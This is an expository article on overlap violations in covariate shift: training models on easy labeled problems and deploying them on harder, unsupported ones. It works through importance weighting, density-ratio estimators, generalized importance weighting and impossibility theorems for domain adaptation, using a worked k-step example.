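# Overlap violations when hard problems are missing from easy training data

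## Easy training problems, hard test problems and the overlap assumption

Supervised learning fits a model to problems with known answers so that it can answer new ones. The simplest statistical guarantees assume that the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Weaker assumptions let the two distributions differ, provided that every problem the model will be used on could also have appeared in training. Statisticians call this condition overlap. It fails when a developer trains a model on easy problems and then uses it on longer, deeper or harder ones that the training set never contained. The theory of such failures draws on machine learning and on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, where overlap is a standard assumption.

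### Why the training problems are easy

A training label is the recorded answer to a problem. Labelling an easy problem takes little effort, but labelling a hard one takes an expert's time, and the expert may still get the answer wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people who have a doctorate or are studying for one can err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions, even though the questions have objective answers.

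Test sets written by experts also contain errors. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, also needed correcting. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

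Labels for easy problems are more reliable than labels for hard ones, but they still contain errors. Reviewers had revised GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the high-school mathematics part of the MMLU benchmark. An expert using the statistical method from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) then found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed. The case for easy data therefore rests partly on its lower cost. Hase and colleagues counted 1,143 high-school questions but only 603 college questions in the five science and computing subjects they took from MMLU.

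One response is to train with labels only on easy problems, which people can label, and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. This carryover is called easy-to-hard generalization, and experiments with language models give mixed results on how far it extends. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the training data contain competition problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 with worked solutions and answers, and problems of levels 4 and 5 without either. This division is realistic because hard questions are often easy to collect, while their answers are scarce.

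The motive is even stronger where nobody can check the answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists easy-to-hard generalization among the methods of scalable oversight, which aims to give models a good training signal on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Other methods try to make hard tasks easier to judge, for instance by breaking them into parts. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether such proposals work for open-ended research tasks. If they do not, training has to rely more on generalization from easier tasks.

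### The definitions, and problems that take k steps

Write x for a problem, y for its correct answer and f for the model. The source distribution P is the distribution of the labeled training problems. The target distribution Q is the distribution of the problems on which people will use the model. A loss function ℓ scores each answer, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The target risk is the expected loss on problems from Q:

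R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

With this loss, the target risk is the error rate in deployment. The source risk R_P(f) is the same average over P, and is the one a developer with easy labels can measure.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer to each input stays the same. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, attribute this assumption to Shimodaira (2000). Because the assumption concerns correct answers rather than recorded ones, mislabeled hard problems do not violate it.

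The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or, for continuous inputs, positive density. Overlap holds if the support of P contains the support of Q. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, note that the same assumption also goes under the names positivity and common support. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) measures how much more common an input is in use than in training. Importance weighting, the classical correction for covariate shift, multiplies each training loss by this ratio. Strict overlap adds a fixed finite limit that w may not exceed. The unsupported mass α is the share of Q that lies outside the support of P:

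α = Q({x : P(x) = 0})

In a small example, each problem has a length k, the number of steps needed to solve it. Length is uniform on 1 to 4 under P and on 1 to 8 under Q, and the two distributions differ only in how often each length occurs. A trained model gets 2% of the problems wrong at each length up to 4.

| Length | P, per length | Q, per length | w | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2% |
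| k = 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 1/8 | undefined | unknown |

The unsupported mass is Q(5) + Q(6) + Q(7) + Q(8) = 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, so half of the problems in use have lengths that training never covers. The source risk is 2%. The target risk is the plain average of the error rates at the eight lengths. The error rate is 2% at four of these lengths, and the labeled data contain no examples of the other four.

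With only eight lengths, overlap and strict overlap are equivalent, because a finite set of finite ratios always has a maximum. They can differ when k has no upper limit. Suppose the probability of a length halves with each extra step under P but falls by only a third under Q. Every length then has positive probability under both, so overlap holds, but w grows by a factor of 4/3 per step and eventually exceeds any bound, so strict overlap fails.

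### Hard and unsupported are different properties

Difficulty depends on the problem and who is trying to solve it, whereas support depends only on the problem and the distribution P. So k is not a scale of difficulty, and "unsupported" does not mean "too hard". Easy and hard problems can each be supported or unsupported.

| | Supported (k up to 4) | Unsupported (k above 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 + 4 (one step) | Add up nine 2s (eight steps) |
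| Hard | A snail in a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres by day and slips back 2 by night. On which day does it get out? (four steps) | Recover a list price from one person's share of a bill, after two discounts, a tax, a currency conversion and a refund (six steps, worked backwards) |

The answer to the snail problem is day 8, because the snail starts that day at 7 metres and leaves the well before it can slip, but day 10 is a tempting wrong answer. The measured error already includes short traps like this one. If one in fifty problems at each short length is a trap, and the model fails on all of the traps and nothing else, its error is 2% at each of those lengths. If traps were twice as common among the short problems the model is used on, its error on those problems would rise to 4%, and a developer could predict the rise from labeled training problems. The developer can't make a similar prediction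 for the sum of nine 2s, even though it looks trivial, without an added assumption that connects long sums to short ones.

Step counts track difficulty for models only loosely. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, to the recorded answers of thousands of language models to benchmark questions. The Rasch model gives every question a difficulty β and every test-taker an ability θ, and sets the chance of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). The rank correlation between a question's estimated difficulty and its number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH figure deserves less weight because the sample held only problems from the dataset's top difficulty level, and a correlation can easily vanish within such a narrow band.

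A third-grade science question about a force that pushes a rolling ball in its direction of motion ranked in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong, while an eighth-grade question about river dams ranked in the easiest tenth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) also warns that chess puzzle difficulty ratings come from human players, and that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models.

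Training on easy data involves two kinds of difficulty. Difficulty for human labelers determines which problems receive labels, and therefore the support of P, while the model's errors depend on what is difficult for the model. Hase and colleagues define easy and hard data by whether humans can label them correctly, which suits the motive for easy-to-hard training. Under this definition, a problem can fall outside the support of P for reasons that have little to do with how well the model will do on it.

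### Three sources of a drop in accuracy

A change of inputs alters how often each problem appears but not its correct answer. This differs from concept shift, in which the correct answer to the same problem changes, as when a new tax rate changes the correct total for the same bill.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned these distinctions into a measurement. Their example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was fitted, and 61% in Maryland. They define a shared distribution S, which puts most weight on inputs that are common in both places, and split the increase in loss from P to Q into three terms:

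- The loss under the training answers on S, minus the same loss on P. This term is large when Q has more of the inputs that were already difficult in training.
- The loss on S under the target answers, minus the loss on S under the training answers. This is the effect of concept shift.
- The loss under the target answers on Q, minus the same loss on S. This term is large when the model does badly on inputs that training rarely or never contained.

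The comparison has to go through S because the expected loss at an input under the training distribution is undefined where P is zero. Each term also has a different remedy. Reweighting the existing data may be enough to correct for an excess of familiar hard cases, but a large third term requires labels on the new inputs.

Cai and colleagues set S proportional to PQ/(P + Q). For problems that take k steps, this quantity is the same for k = 1 to 4 and zero from k = 5 on, so S equals P and the first term is zero. The concept-shift term is also zero because the correct answers do not change. The third term therefore accounts for the whole difference between the target risk and 2%. Cai and colleagues can estimate this term because they assume a modest number of labeled examples from Q, but a developer who has labels only for easy problems lacks those examples. The third term also combines inputs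 that are rare in training with inputs that are impossible there, even though the two have very different consequences for what can be guaranteed.

### All, some or none of the target supported

There are three cases, depending on α. If α = 0, P supports every problem in use, so overlap holds, although Q may still be very different from P, as when P is uniform on k = 1 to 4 and users mostly submit four-step problems. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, P supports only part of the target, as in the α = 1/2 case above. If α = 1, the two supports are disjoint, as when a user sends the model only problems with five to eight steps.

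In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) divide the first two situations into four cases: identical supports, a wider training support, a wider test support, and supports that each contain something the other lacks. They do not include entirely separate supports. α is zero in the first two cases and positive in the last two, where some test problems fall outside the training support. Fang and colleagues ignore differences between supports that have probability zero, which is also why α is a probability and not a count of missing problems. They think the last two cases are now more common, because of biases in how people collect data.

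Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization often train models only on easy problems and test them on hard ones. Hase and colleagues, for example, split GSM8K by the number of reasoning steps, with 2 or 3 steps as easy and 6 to 11 as hard, and left out the problems in between. A model trained on the easy part and tested on the hard part is in the situation α = 1, but only with respect to its labeled data. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of other text, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the test questions were absent from it.

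### Absent from the sample, or probability zero

Support is a property of the distribution P, but a developer usually has only a sample from P. Suppose that a training set of 1,000 problems contains none with five steps. Such problems may have probability zero under P, or they may just be rare. If their probability is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time, and if it is 0.003, about 5% of the time. A finite sample therefore cannot prove that the probability is zero, although a single five-step problem in the data would disprove it.

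A test problem is normally absent from the training sample, even when P and Q are identical. Most two-step word problems in use, for example, will combine names and numbers in a way that no training problem did. Learning from a sample ordinarily includes generalizing to such problems.

Epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of overlap violation. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) call a violation deterministic when members of some group could not have received a treatment, and stochastic when nobody from that group happens to have received it in the sample. A deterministic violation entails a stochastic one, but a stochastic violation can occur on its own, as *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) also notes.

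Zivich and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a table of patients in which one group has fifteen treated members and no untreated ones. They describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, people in this group cannot go untreated. In the other, they go untreated with probability 1%, and the researchers were "unlucky" to see none, although at that rate a group of fifteen would have no untreated members about 86% of the time. The table is the same either way, so researchers need knowledge from outside the data to tell which population they sampled.

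They tie the distinction to what a researcher can learn. A quantity is identified if the available data and assumptions determine its value. A deterministic violation is a failure of identification, because the data and assumptions don't determine the value however large the sample is. A stochastic violation is a failure of estimation, which more data can in principle fix, at least when the inputs fall into a small number of groups. The outside knowledge is often available for a set of easy training problems, because somebody chose the rule that admitted them. If the rule excludes every problem with more than four steps and works perfectly, five-step problems have probability zero, and collecting more data under the same rule will never produce one. If the step counter sometimes miscounts, a few longer problems get in, so their probability is small but positive and a large enough collection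 will contain some.

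## What importance weighting computes when hard problems are absent

A developer whose selection rule excludes every problem with more than four steps can still multiply each training loss by w(x). Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with the idea of weighting log-likelihood terms this way. The same weights can be used to train a model or to estimate the error rate of a finished one. Without overlap, the calculation still returns a number, but it may be far from the target risk.

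### The step that needs overlap

Let r(x) be the expected loss of a fixed model f at input x. Under covariate shift r(x) is the same in training and in use, because the correct answers do not change. For inputs that one can list, the expected weighted loss works out as follows (for continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums):

(1) E_P[w(x) r(x)] = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · r(x), over all x with P(x) > 0

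(2) = Σ Q(x) r(x), over all x with P(x) > 0

(3) = Σ Q(x) r(x), over all x, which is R_Q(f)

Line 1 writes out the definitions, and P(x) cancels in line 2. Line 3 extends the sum from the supported inputs to all inputs. The extra terms are zero because overlap makes Q(x) zero wherever P(x) is zero.

The overlap condition is easy to miss. Kimura and Hino cancel the training density over the whole input space, which is valid only if that density is positive wherever the test density is. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) describes the weighted average loss on a sample as an unbiased estimator of the test risk for any fixed model. That is true under overlap, which Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) state as a condition of the importance weighting identity in *MANDOLINE*.

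Without overlap the derivation stops at line 2, and the target risk has a second part:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) r(x)] + α · R_U(f)

Here R_U(f) is the average loss on the target problems outside the support of P. Losses are never negative, so the weighted loss can't exceed the target risk, and it is too low whenever the model errs on unsupported problems. Kimura and Hino mention experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which various weighted estimates were consistently lower than the expected error. Missing support would produce that pattern, but so can a few very large weights that rarely appear in a sample, so the finding alone does not identify the cause.

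### The estimate for problems that take k steps

In the running example, each length from 1 to 4 has probability 1/4 under P, a weight of 1/2 and an error rate of 2%. The weighted estimate is therefore 4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 2% = 1%. It omits half the error rate on problems with five to eight steps. Because that error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the true target risk can lie anywhere from 1% to 51%, while the estimate stays at 1%.

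| Error rate at k = 5 to 8 | Target risk | Weighted estimate | Estimate with weights rescaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 40% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 51% | 1% | 2% |

The weights themselves contain a warning. Their average over the training distribution is the share of Q that P supports:

E_P[w(x)] = Σ Q(x), over all x with P(x) > 0, = 1 − α

Under overlap, this average is 1. In the example it is 1/2, and the shortfall of 1/2 equals α. A developer who had the correct weights could therefore use them to calculate how much of the target is missing from the training data, without any labels from the target.

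People often rescale the weights so that they average 1. Chen and colleagues do this for every method they compare and note that it can reduce the variance of the estimate. In the example, rescaling turns each weight of 1/2 into 1, which removes the sign that some target problems are missing from the training data. It therefore gives the source risk of 2%, as if the inputs had not shifted. The rescaled estimate is the error rate on the target problems that training supports. It equals the target risk only if the model errs equally often on the other target problems, and it can be too high as well as too low, as the first row of the table shows.

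The direction of the mistake also depends on whether the developer weights errors or correct answers. Weighting correct answers gives 1/2 × 98% = 49%, which makes the model appear to fail on about half of all problems. The two unscaled figures, 1% wrong and 49% right, add up to 50%, and the other 50% is the unsupported mass.

If α = 1, every labeled problem has weight zero, so the estimate is zero. Chen and colleagues give an example with two features, where the second lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. The loss does not depend on that feature, yet the weighted estimate is always zero. Rescaling can't help, because it would divide zero by zero.

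In the k-step example, weighting helps training no more than it helps evaluation. Multiplying every training loss by 1/2 halves the objective but doesn't change which model minimizes it. Unequal weights could change which model training favours, but only by emphasizing some short problems more than others.

### What estimated weights look like

Developers rarely know P and Q, so they estimate the density ratio from training inputs and a sample of unlabeled target inputs. Three common estimators give different results when support is missing. The figures below for the k-step example assume unlimited data.

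Sugiyama and colleagues introduced the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), which fits the ratio directly instead of estimating the two distributions and dividing. The estimate ŵ(x) is a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on target inputs. KLIEP sets their heights to maximize the average of log ŵ over the target inputs while keeping the average of ŵ over the training inputs at 1. When overlap holds, this brings the reweighted training distribution ŵ(x)P(x) as close to Q as these functions allow in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

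Without overlap, that divergence is infinite for every choice of ŵ. Sugiyama and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the training density is positive on the whole input domain, and their convergence proofs also need the ratio to stay between two positive constants. The procedure still runs when the assumption fails, but it requires the weights to average 1, so the weight missing from longer problems is added to the training problems. If the bell-shaped functions are very narrow, the fitted weights in the k-step example are 1/2 for one, two and three steps and 5/2 for four steps. Four-step problems receive the missing half of the weight because the tails of the functions centred on longer problems overlap the training data mainly at k = 4. The estimate is 2%, because the error rate is the same at all four lengths. If the model made more mistakes on four-step problems, the estimate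 would rise, but it would still contain no information about mistakes on longer problems.

Kernel mean matching weights the training inputs so that the weighted average of their features is close to the average of the target features. The features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel distinguishes short problems from long ones, no weighting of short problems can reproduce the features of long ones, so the method finds the closest match. If the kernel is so narrow that it treats different lengths as unrelated, the closest match has the correct weights of 1/2, provided the weights can average less than 1. If the developer forces the average to be 1, all four weights become 1 and the estimate rises from 1% to 2%. In both cases the two feature averages still differ, which is a further sign of missing support, although noise in real samples also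 makes them differ.

A classifier can also supply the weights. The developer trains it to tell source inputs from target inputs and converts its predicted probabilities into odds. With samples of equal size, a four-step problem comes from the target with probability (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3, so the odds are 1/2, which is the correct weight. A six-step problem must come from the target, so its odds are infinite, but this weight never enters the estimate because no labeled problem has six steps. An accurate classifier therefore detects the missing support, but the weighted loss does not reflect it. A simple classifier may get the weights wrong even for short problems. Logistic regression on k makes the log-odds linear in k, so it gives four-step problems more weight than one-step problems, although the true ratio is the same for both.

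### Mandoline's simulation of support shift

Chen and colleagues tested classifier-based weights in a simulation in which the source and target supports gradually separate. Each data point has a hidden binary property, which takes its first value with probability 25% in the source and 75% in the target. A numerical feature depends on this property, and the label depends only on the numerical feature. The researchers then added a spurious feature that equals 1 for every target point but with a small probability p for source points. They estimated the average label in the target from 10,000 source and 10,000 target points, repeating the simulation for several values of p and several random seeds.

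The score is the average error of the estimate divided by the average difference between the source and target labels, so a score of 1 means that weighting did no better than ignoring the shift. For small p, the classifier-based estimate scored above 1. Mandoline, the paper's own method, scored 0.01. It computes weights only from properties that a user selects with yes-or-no tests called slicing functions, and here the hidden property was the only one selected.

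Overlap holds in this simulation for every positive p and fails only at p = 0. Chen and colleagues observe that logistic regression can still work well with fully separate supports if the developer regularizes the classifier and rescales the weights, because no source point then receives an extreme weight. It does worse when the supports are nearly separate. At p = 0.001, about ten of the 10,000 source points have the spurious feature, and the classifier gives them very high weights. The poor scores thus come from the variance of large weights on rare inputs, not from the missing term α · R_U(f).

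Mandoline's score depends on the design of the simulation, in which the spurious feature has no effect on the labels, so leaving it out of the weights is correct. For problems that take k steps, the equivalent would be to ignore length and report 2%, which is right only if the error rate does not change with length. Mandoline's assumptions rule out support shift in the properties it weights on, and they rule out any effect on the loss from properties that a user leaves out as irrelevant.

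On real data, Chen and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, using SNLI, an older dataset for the same task. In HANS, the second sentence always reuses words from the first, and in half of the pairs it does not follow. In SNLI, it does not follow in only 1.7% of the pairs with such reuse. The researchers therefore moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source data. With a single slicing function for word reuse, the accuracy estimate was still off by 16.9 percentage points on average. Adding three more kinds of slicing function reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding another built from classifier-based weights reduced it to 0.6.

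### Generalized importance weighting

Fang and colleagues made labels from outside the training support a formal part of the method. They distinguish four cases by how the training and target supports relate. In the two cases where the training support covers the whole target, they prove that the weighted loss equals the target risk for every model. In the other two, where some of the target lies outside the training support, they prove that it is strictly lower. The strict inequality requires a loss that is always positive, such as cross-entropy, which penalizes even a correct answer given with less than full confidence. With a loss of 0 or 1, the two can be equal, as they are when the model solves every long problem.

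Fang and colleagues show with a small example that a low estimate need not lead to a bad model. Four squares form a two-by-two grid, and the training data cover only the two on the left, red above and blue below. In one version the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours on the left, and in the other the colours are swapped. The weights are 1/2 in both versions. A classifier that extends the horizontal boundary to the right gets everything right in the first version but only half right in the second. In their experiment with 200 training points, weighted training did very well in the first version and very poorly in the second.

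Their remedy, generalized importance weighting, estimates the two parts of the target risk from different data:

R_Q(f) = (1 − α) · E_P[v(x) r(x)] + α · R_U(f)

The weight v(x) compares P with only the supported part of Q, so it averages 1. In the k-step example, v is 1 at every short length, and the first part is 1/2 × 2% = 1%. The published formula uses the ordinary ratio w instead of v. Taken literally, the formula applies the factor 1 − α twice and gives 0.5%, but the implementation fits the weights only to target examples inside the support, which avoids the double counting.

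The method needs a small labeled validation set from the target distribution, and it proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a neural network briefly on the training data and use one of its inner layers as features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This is a classifier that learns the region a single dataset occupies, without any counterexamples.
3. Score each validation example with it, and sort the examples into those inside and those outside the training support. The share outside is the estimate of α.
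4. Train the network on the weighted training data together with the validation examples from outside, which keep their ordinary loss.

Fang and colleagues tested this on image datasets from which they had removed part of the training support. MNIST and Color-MNIST contain handwritten digits, and CIFAR-20 contains photographs in 20 broad categories of five classes each. The validation sets had only two images per digit and ten per class for the photographs. In the table, "weighting" means a recent form of importance weighting for neural networks, and "fine-tuning" means training on the source data and then on all of the validation labels.

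| Task | Training images | Test images | Weighting | Fine-tuning | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 | 80.5% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Color-MNIST, which digit | Red | Red, green and blue | 39.5% | 80.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-20, which category | Two classes per category | All five classes | 55.8% | 42.8% | 59.7% |

Importance weighting scored 39.5% on Color-MNIST, about what a model would score if it read every red digit correctly and guessed the rest (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%). It used the validation set only to compute weights for red digits, so the network never trained on any other colour. A variant that caps the weights scored 39.3%, so the size of the weights was not the problem.

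Much of generalized weighting's advantage over ordinary weighting comes from training on labels that ordinary weighting uses only to compute the weights. Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it trains on the same labels, and generalized weighting still beat it by 7 to 17 percentage points. The advantage over other methods that use labeled target data was less consistent. One of these methods, which pulls together the features of source and target images from the same class, reached 94.4% on MNIST and 60.9% on CIFAR-20, where it slightly beat generalized weighting.

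Supported and unsupported examples were easy to separate in these datasets, where the one-class scores formed two distinct peaks. To test how mistakes in the split would affect accuracy, Fang and colleagues deliberately misassigned validation examples on MNIST, with 20% of the training labels also wrong. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 86.8% when they moved 70% of the unsupported examples to the supported side, but only to 93.6% when they moved 70% of the supported examples the other way. Treating unsupported examples as supported lowers accuracy more because it brings the method closer to ordinary importance weighting.

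The paper lists three limitations. The validation data must follow the target distribution exactly, and the validation set must not be too small. The unsupported examples are also used for both training and validation, which can make the model look better on that part of the target than it is. A developer with only easy labels cannot meet the first requirement, because the labels for the hard problems were too expensive or too unreliable to collect.

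A modest number of such labels would still narrow the range greatly if the developer used them only to measure error. Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen target problems with five to eight steps, and the model's answers disagree with 20 of the labels. The estimated target risk is then 1% + 1/2 × 20% = 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The original range was 1% to 51%. The interval does not account for expert mistakes. If the model was right in 10 of the 20 disagreements, the estimate should have been 6%.

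## Why easy labels cannot settle the answers to unsupported problems

Without expert labels for the long problems, the target risk in the k-step example could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. Neither better weights nor more easy problems can narrow that range, because two rules for the correct answers can fit all the data a developer has and still give different answers to every long problem.

### Two rules that agree up to four steps

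If you fold a sheet of paper in half k times, the number of layers doubles with each fold, giving 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. Now suppose you start with one point on a circle. At each step, you add another point and draw straight lines from it to all the earlier points, placing it so that no three lines cross at the same spot. The number of regions inside the circle is also 2, 4, 8 and 16 after the first four steps, but it is 31 after the fifth.

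| Steps k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of paper | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Regions in the circle | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 | 163 |

The two counts differ at every later step too. Suppose that a learner, meaning any procedure that turns data into predictions, receives only k and has to predict the count. Its labels come from either the paper or the circle, but nobody tells it which. It cannot find out, for the following reasons:

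1. The labels cover only k = 1 to 4, where paper and circle give the same counts. The labeled data therefore look the same in both cases.
2. An unlabeled target problem is just a value of k from Q, and Q is the same in both cases.
3. A learner's predictions depend only on its data and perhaps on some random choices. It therefore makes the same predictions, or picks among them with the same probabilities, in both cases.
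4. At every k above 4 the two counts differ, so no single prediction is right for both.

The learner's error rates on long problems when the labels come from paper and when they come from the circle therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Since long problems make up half of Q, the target risk in that case is at least 25%, even if the learner makes no mistakes on short problems. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between the two counts has an expected error rate of 50% on long problems in either case, and no learner can guarantee less. Adding a million more problems with one to four steps would not change these bounds.

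The guarantee gets worse when there are more candidate rules. If m rules agree on all short problems and give m different answers to every long one, a prediction on a long problem can be right under at most one of them. The predictor's error rates on long problems under the m rules then add up to at least m − 1, so the highest is at least 1 − 1/m. With ten such rules, the highest error rate is at least 90%. Yes-or-no questions allow only two such rules, but questions with numerical answers allow any number of them.

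Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state the general point in terms of identification. If two rules fit the labeled source data, the target inputs and every assumption, but predict different answers on the target, the target answers are not identified. To settle them, a developer needs labels from outside the support of P or an assumption that excludes one of the rules. Allowing the learner to abstain can avoid some errors, but it does not settle the answers.

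### Knowledge from outside the labels

The example hid the problem text from the learner. Anyone who reads "fold the paper five times" and knows how paper behaves can work out the answer, 32, without a label. Similarly, the meaning of addition fixes the sum of nine 2s at 18. The two-rules argument implies only that labels for short sums cannot settle the answers to longer ones for a learner that does not already know what addition is.

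A language model may have learned this knowledge from other text in its training. The argument then applies to the easy labels and that text together, and it fails if the text excludes every rule except the right one. A developer who wants a guarantee for long problems therefore has to state what the model already knows, which the easy labels cannot confirm.

### What covariate shift and unlabeled hard problems add

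Covariate shift does not help to choose between paper and circle. It assumes that a problem has the same answer in training and in use, but a five-step problem never occurs in training, so both counts satisfy the assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift constrains little even for problems that training could have contained. When the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the training and the test sample, so almost any pattern of labels in the two samples is consistent with the assumption.

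Unlabeled hard problems show a developer which lengths people submit and how often, which is enough to work out that α is 1/2. They also show where expert labels would be most useful. But a list of problems with five to eight steps contains no counts, so the developer cannot use it to tell whether the right count is 32 or 31.

The weakest premise is that Q is the same in both cases. Most people can double a number in their heads, so they might send the model fewer long problems if the counts were layers of paper. A large share of long problems would then be evidence for the circle. To use this evidence, the developer has to assume a link between the questions people ask and the correct answers. In *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, Urner (2013) considers some relation between inputs and labels crucial for getting useful information from unlabeled data in classification.

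### Preferring the simpler rule

Most people who see 2, 4, 8, 16 expect 32 next, because doubling is the simpler rule. That is correct for the layers in a sheet of paper folded repeatedly in half, but when the numbers are the most regions that can be made by joining points on a circle with straight lines, the next is 31. The belief that the simpler rule is more likely to be right is therefore an assumption about which problems the developer will meet, and the easy labels don't support it.

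Suppose the developer starts out 90% sure that the labels come from paper. Both rules predict the easy labels equally well, so the probability stays at 90% no matter how many of these labels the developer sees. The best policy is to predict by doubling, which gives an average error rate of 10% on long problems and adds 5 percentage points to the target risk. Both figures depend on the starting probability. If it had been 60%, the error rate would be 40%.

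*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops a general version of this approach. It places a probability distribution over the possible combinations of source, target and correct rule. It then derives a lower limit on any learner's risk from the uncertainty about target answers that remains after the learner has seen its data. This limit is less pessimistic than a worst-case one, but it requires someone to specify the distribution.

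Sometimes preferring the simplest rule that fits the source doesn't determine which rule to pick. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square, and the correct answer is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source contains only the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target contains only the other two. The correct rule fits the source perfectly, but so does a rule that answers 1 in the left half and 0 in the right half. Both rules check one coordinate against one cutoff, so they are equally simple, but the left-half rule is wrong on every target point.

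An assumption about the form of the rule can exclude more alternatives. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a learner is guaranteed to eventually get the target right only if there is overlap or the correct rule has a known parametric form. For example, if the developer knows that the count has the form a·bᵏ, the labels for one and two steps fix a = 1 and b = 2. That form excludes the circle's region count, as would any other class of rules that contains doubling but not the region count.

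### Pairs of assumptions that are not enough

Ben-David and colleagues asked which assumptions can guarantee success for a learner with labeled source problems and unlabeled target problems. They considered covariate shift and two assumptions that depend on a class of candidate rules:

- **Similar inputs:** for any two rules in the class, the set of inputs on which they disagree has nearly the same probability in the source and the target.
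- **A good joint rule:** some rule in the class has a low error on both the source and the target.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint rule are together enough for domain adaptation without covariate shift, even for a learner that simply fits the source data. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is enough on its own, even with covariate shift.

Their constructions use points on a line and threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. To show that similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough, they alternate source and target points at equal distances. Every source point has the answer 0. The target points all have the answer 1 or all have the answer 0, and the learner cannot tell which. Two threshold rules disagree only on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source points and the target points.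 With six points of each kind, the shares differ by at most 1/6, and adding points makes the difference as small as one likes. Since no point belongs to both distributions, covariate shift holds whichever answers the target has.

For problems that take k steps, the equivalent would be to train on odd values of k and test on even ones. Unsupported problems can therefore fall between the training problems in length, not only beyond them. Without a further assumption, the labels for the shorter and longer training problems still don't determine the answers to the problems in between.

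The construction for a good joint rule places the target where the source has little data. In a version with round numbers, the source is spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, and its answers are all 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. The target lies between 0.99 and 1, where source and target points alternate as before. The target's answers are again either all 1 or all 0.

| Target answers | Good joint rule | Source error | Target error |
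|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Always answer 1 | 2% | 0% |
| All 0 | Answer 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it | 1% | 0% |

Each case has a good joint rule, but the data do not show which rule is the right one. Each rule gets every target problem wrong in the other case.

Ben-David and colleagues use almost the same example to show that reweighting can help or harm. Their method matches the probabilities of intervals instead of single points, so it gives nearly all the weight to source points above 0.99. These points have the answer 1, so the method answers 1 everywhere. A learner that ignores the target inputs picks the cutoff at 0.97 because that cutoff has the lower source error. Reweighting is completely right when the target answers are 1 and completely wrong when they are 0, and the reverse is true of the learner that ignores the target inputs.

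The theorems fix the source and the target inputs in advance. They show that, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labeling of the target leads to an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This rules out a guarantee, but a particular learner may still succeed on a particular task. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation to a new distribution clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines. They see the challenge as finding assumptions that experts can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely and that are strong enough for a guarantee.

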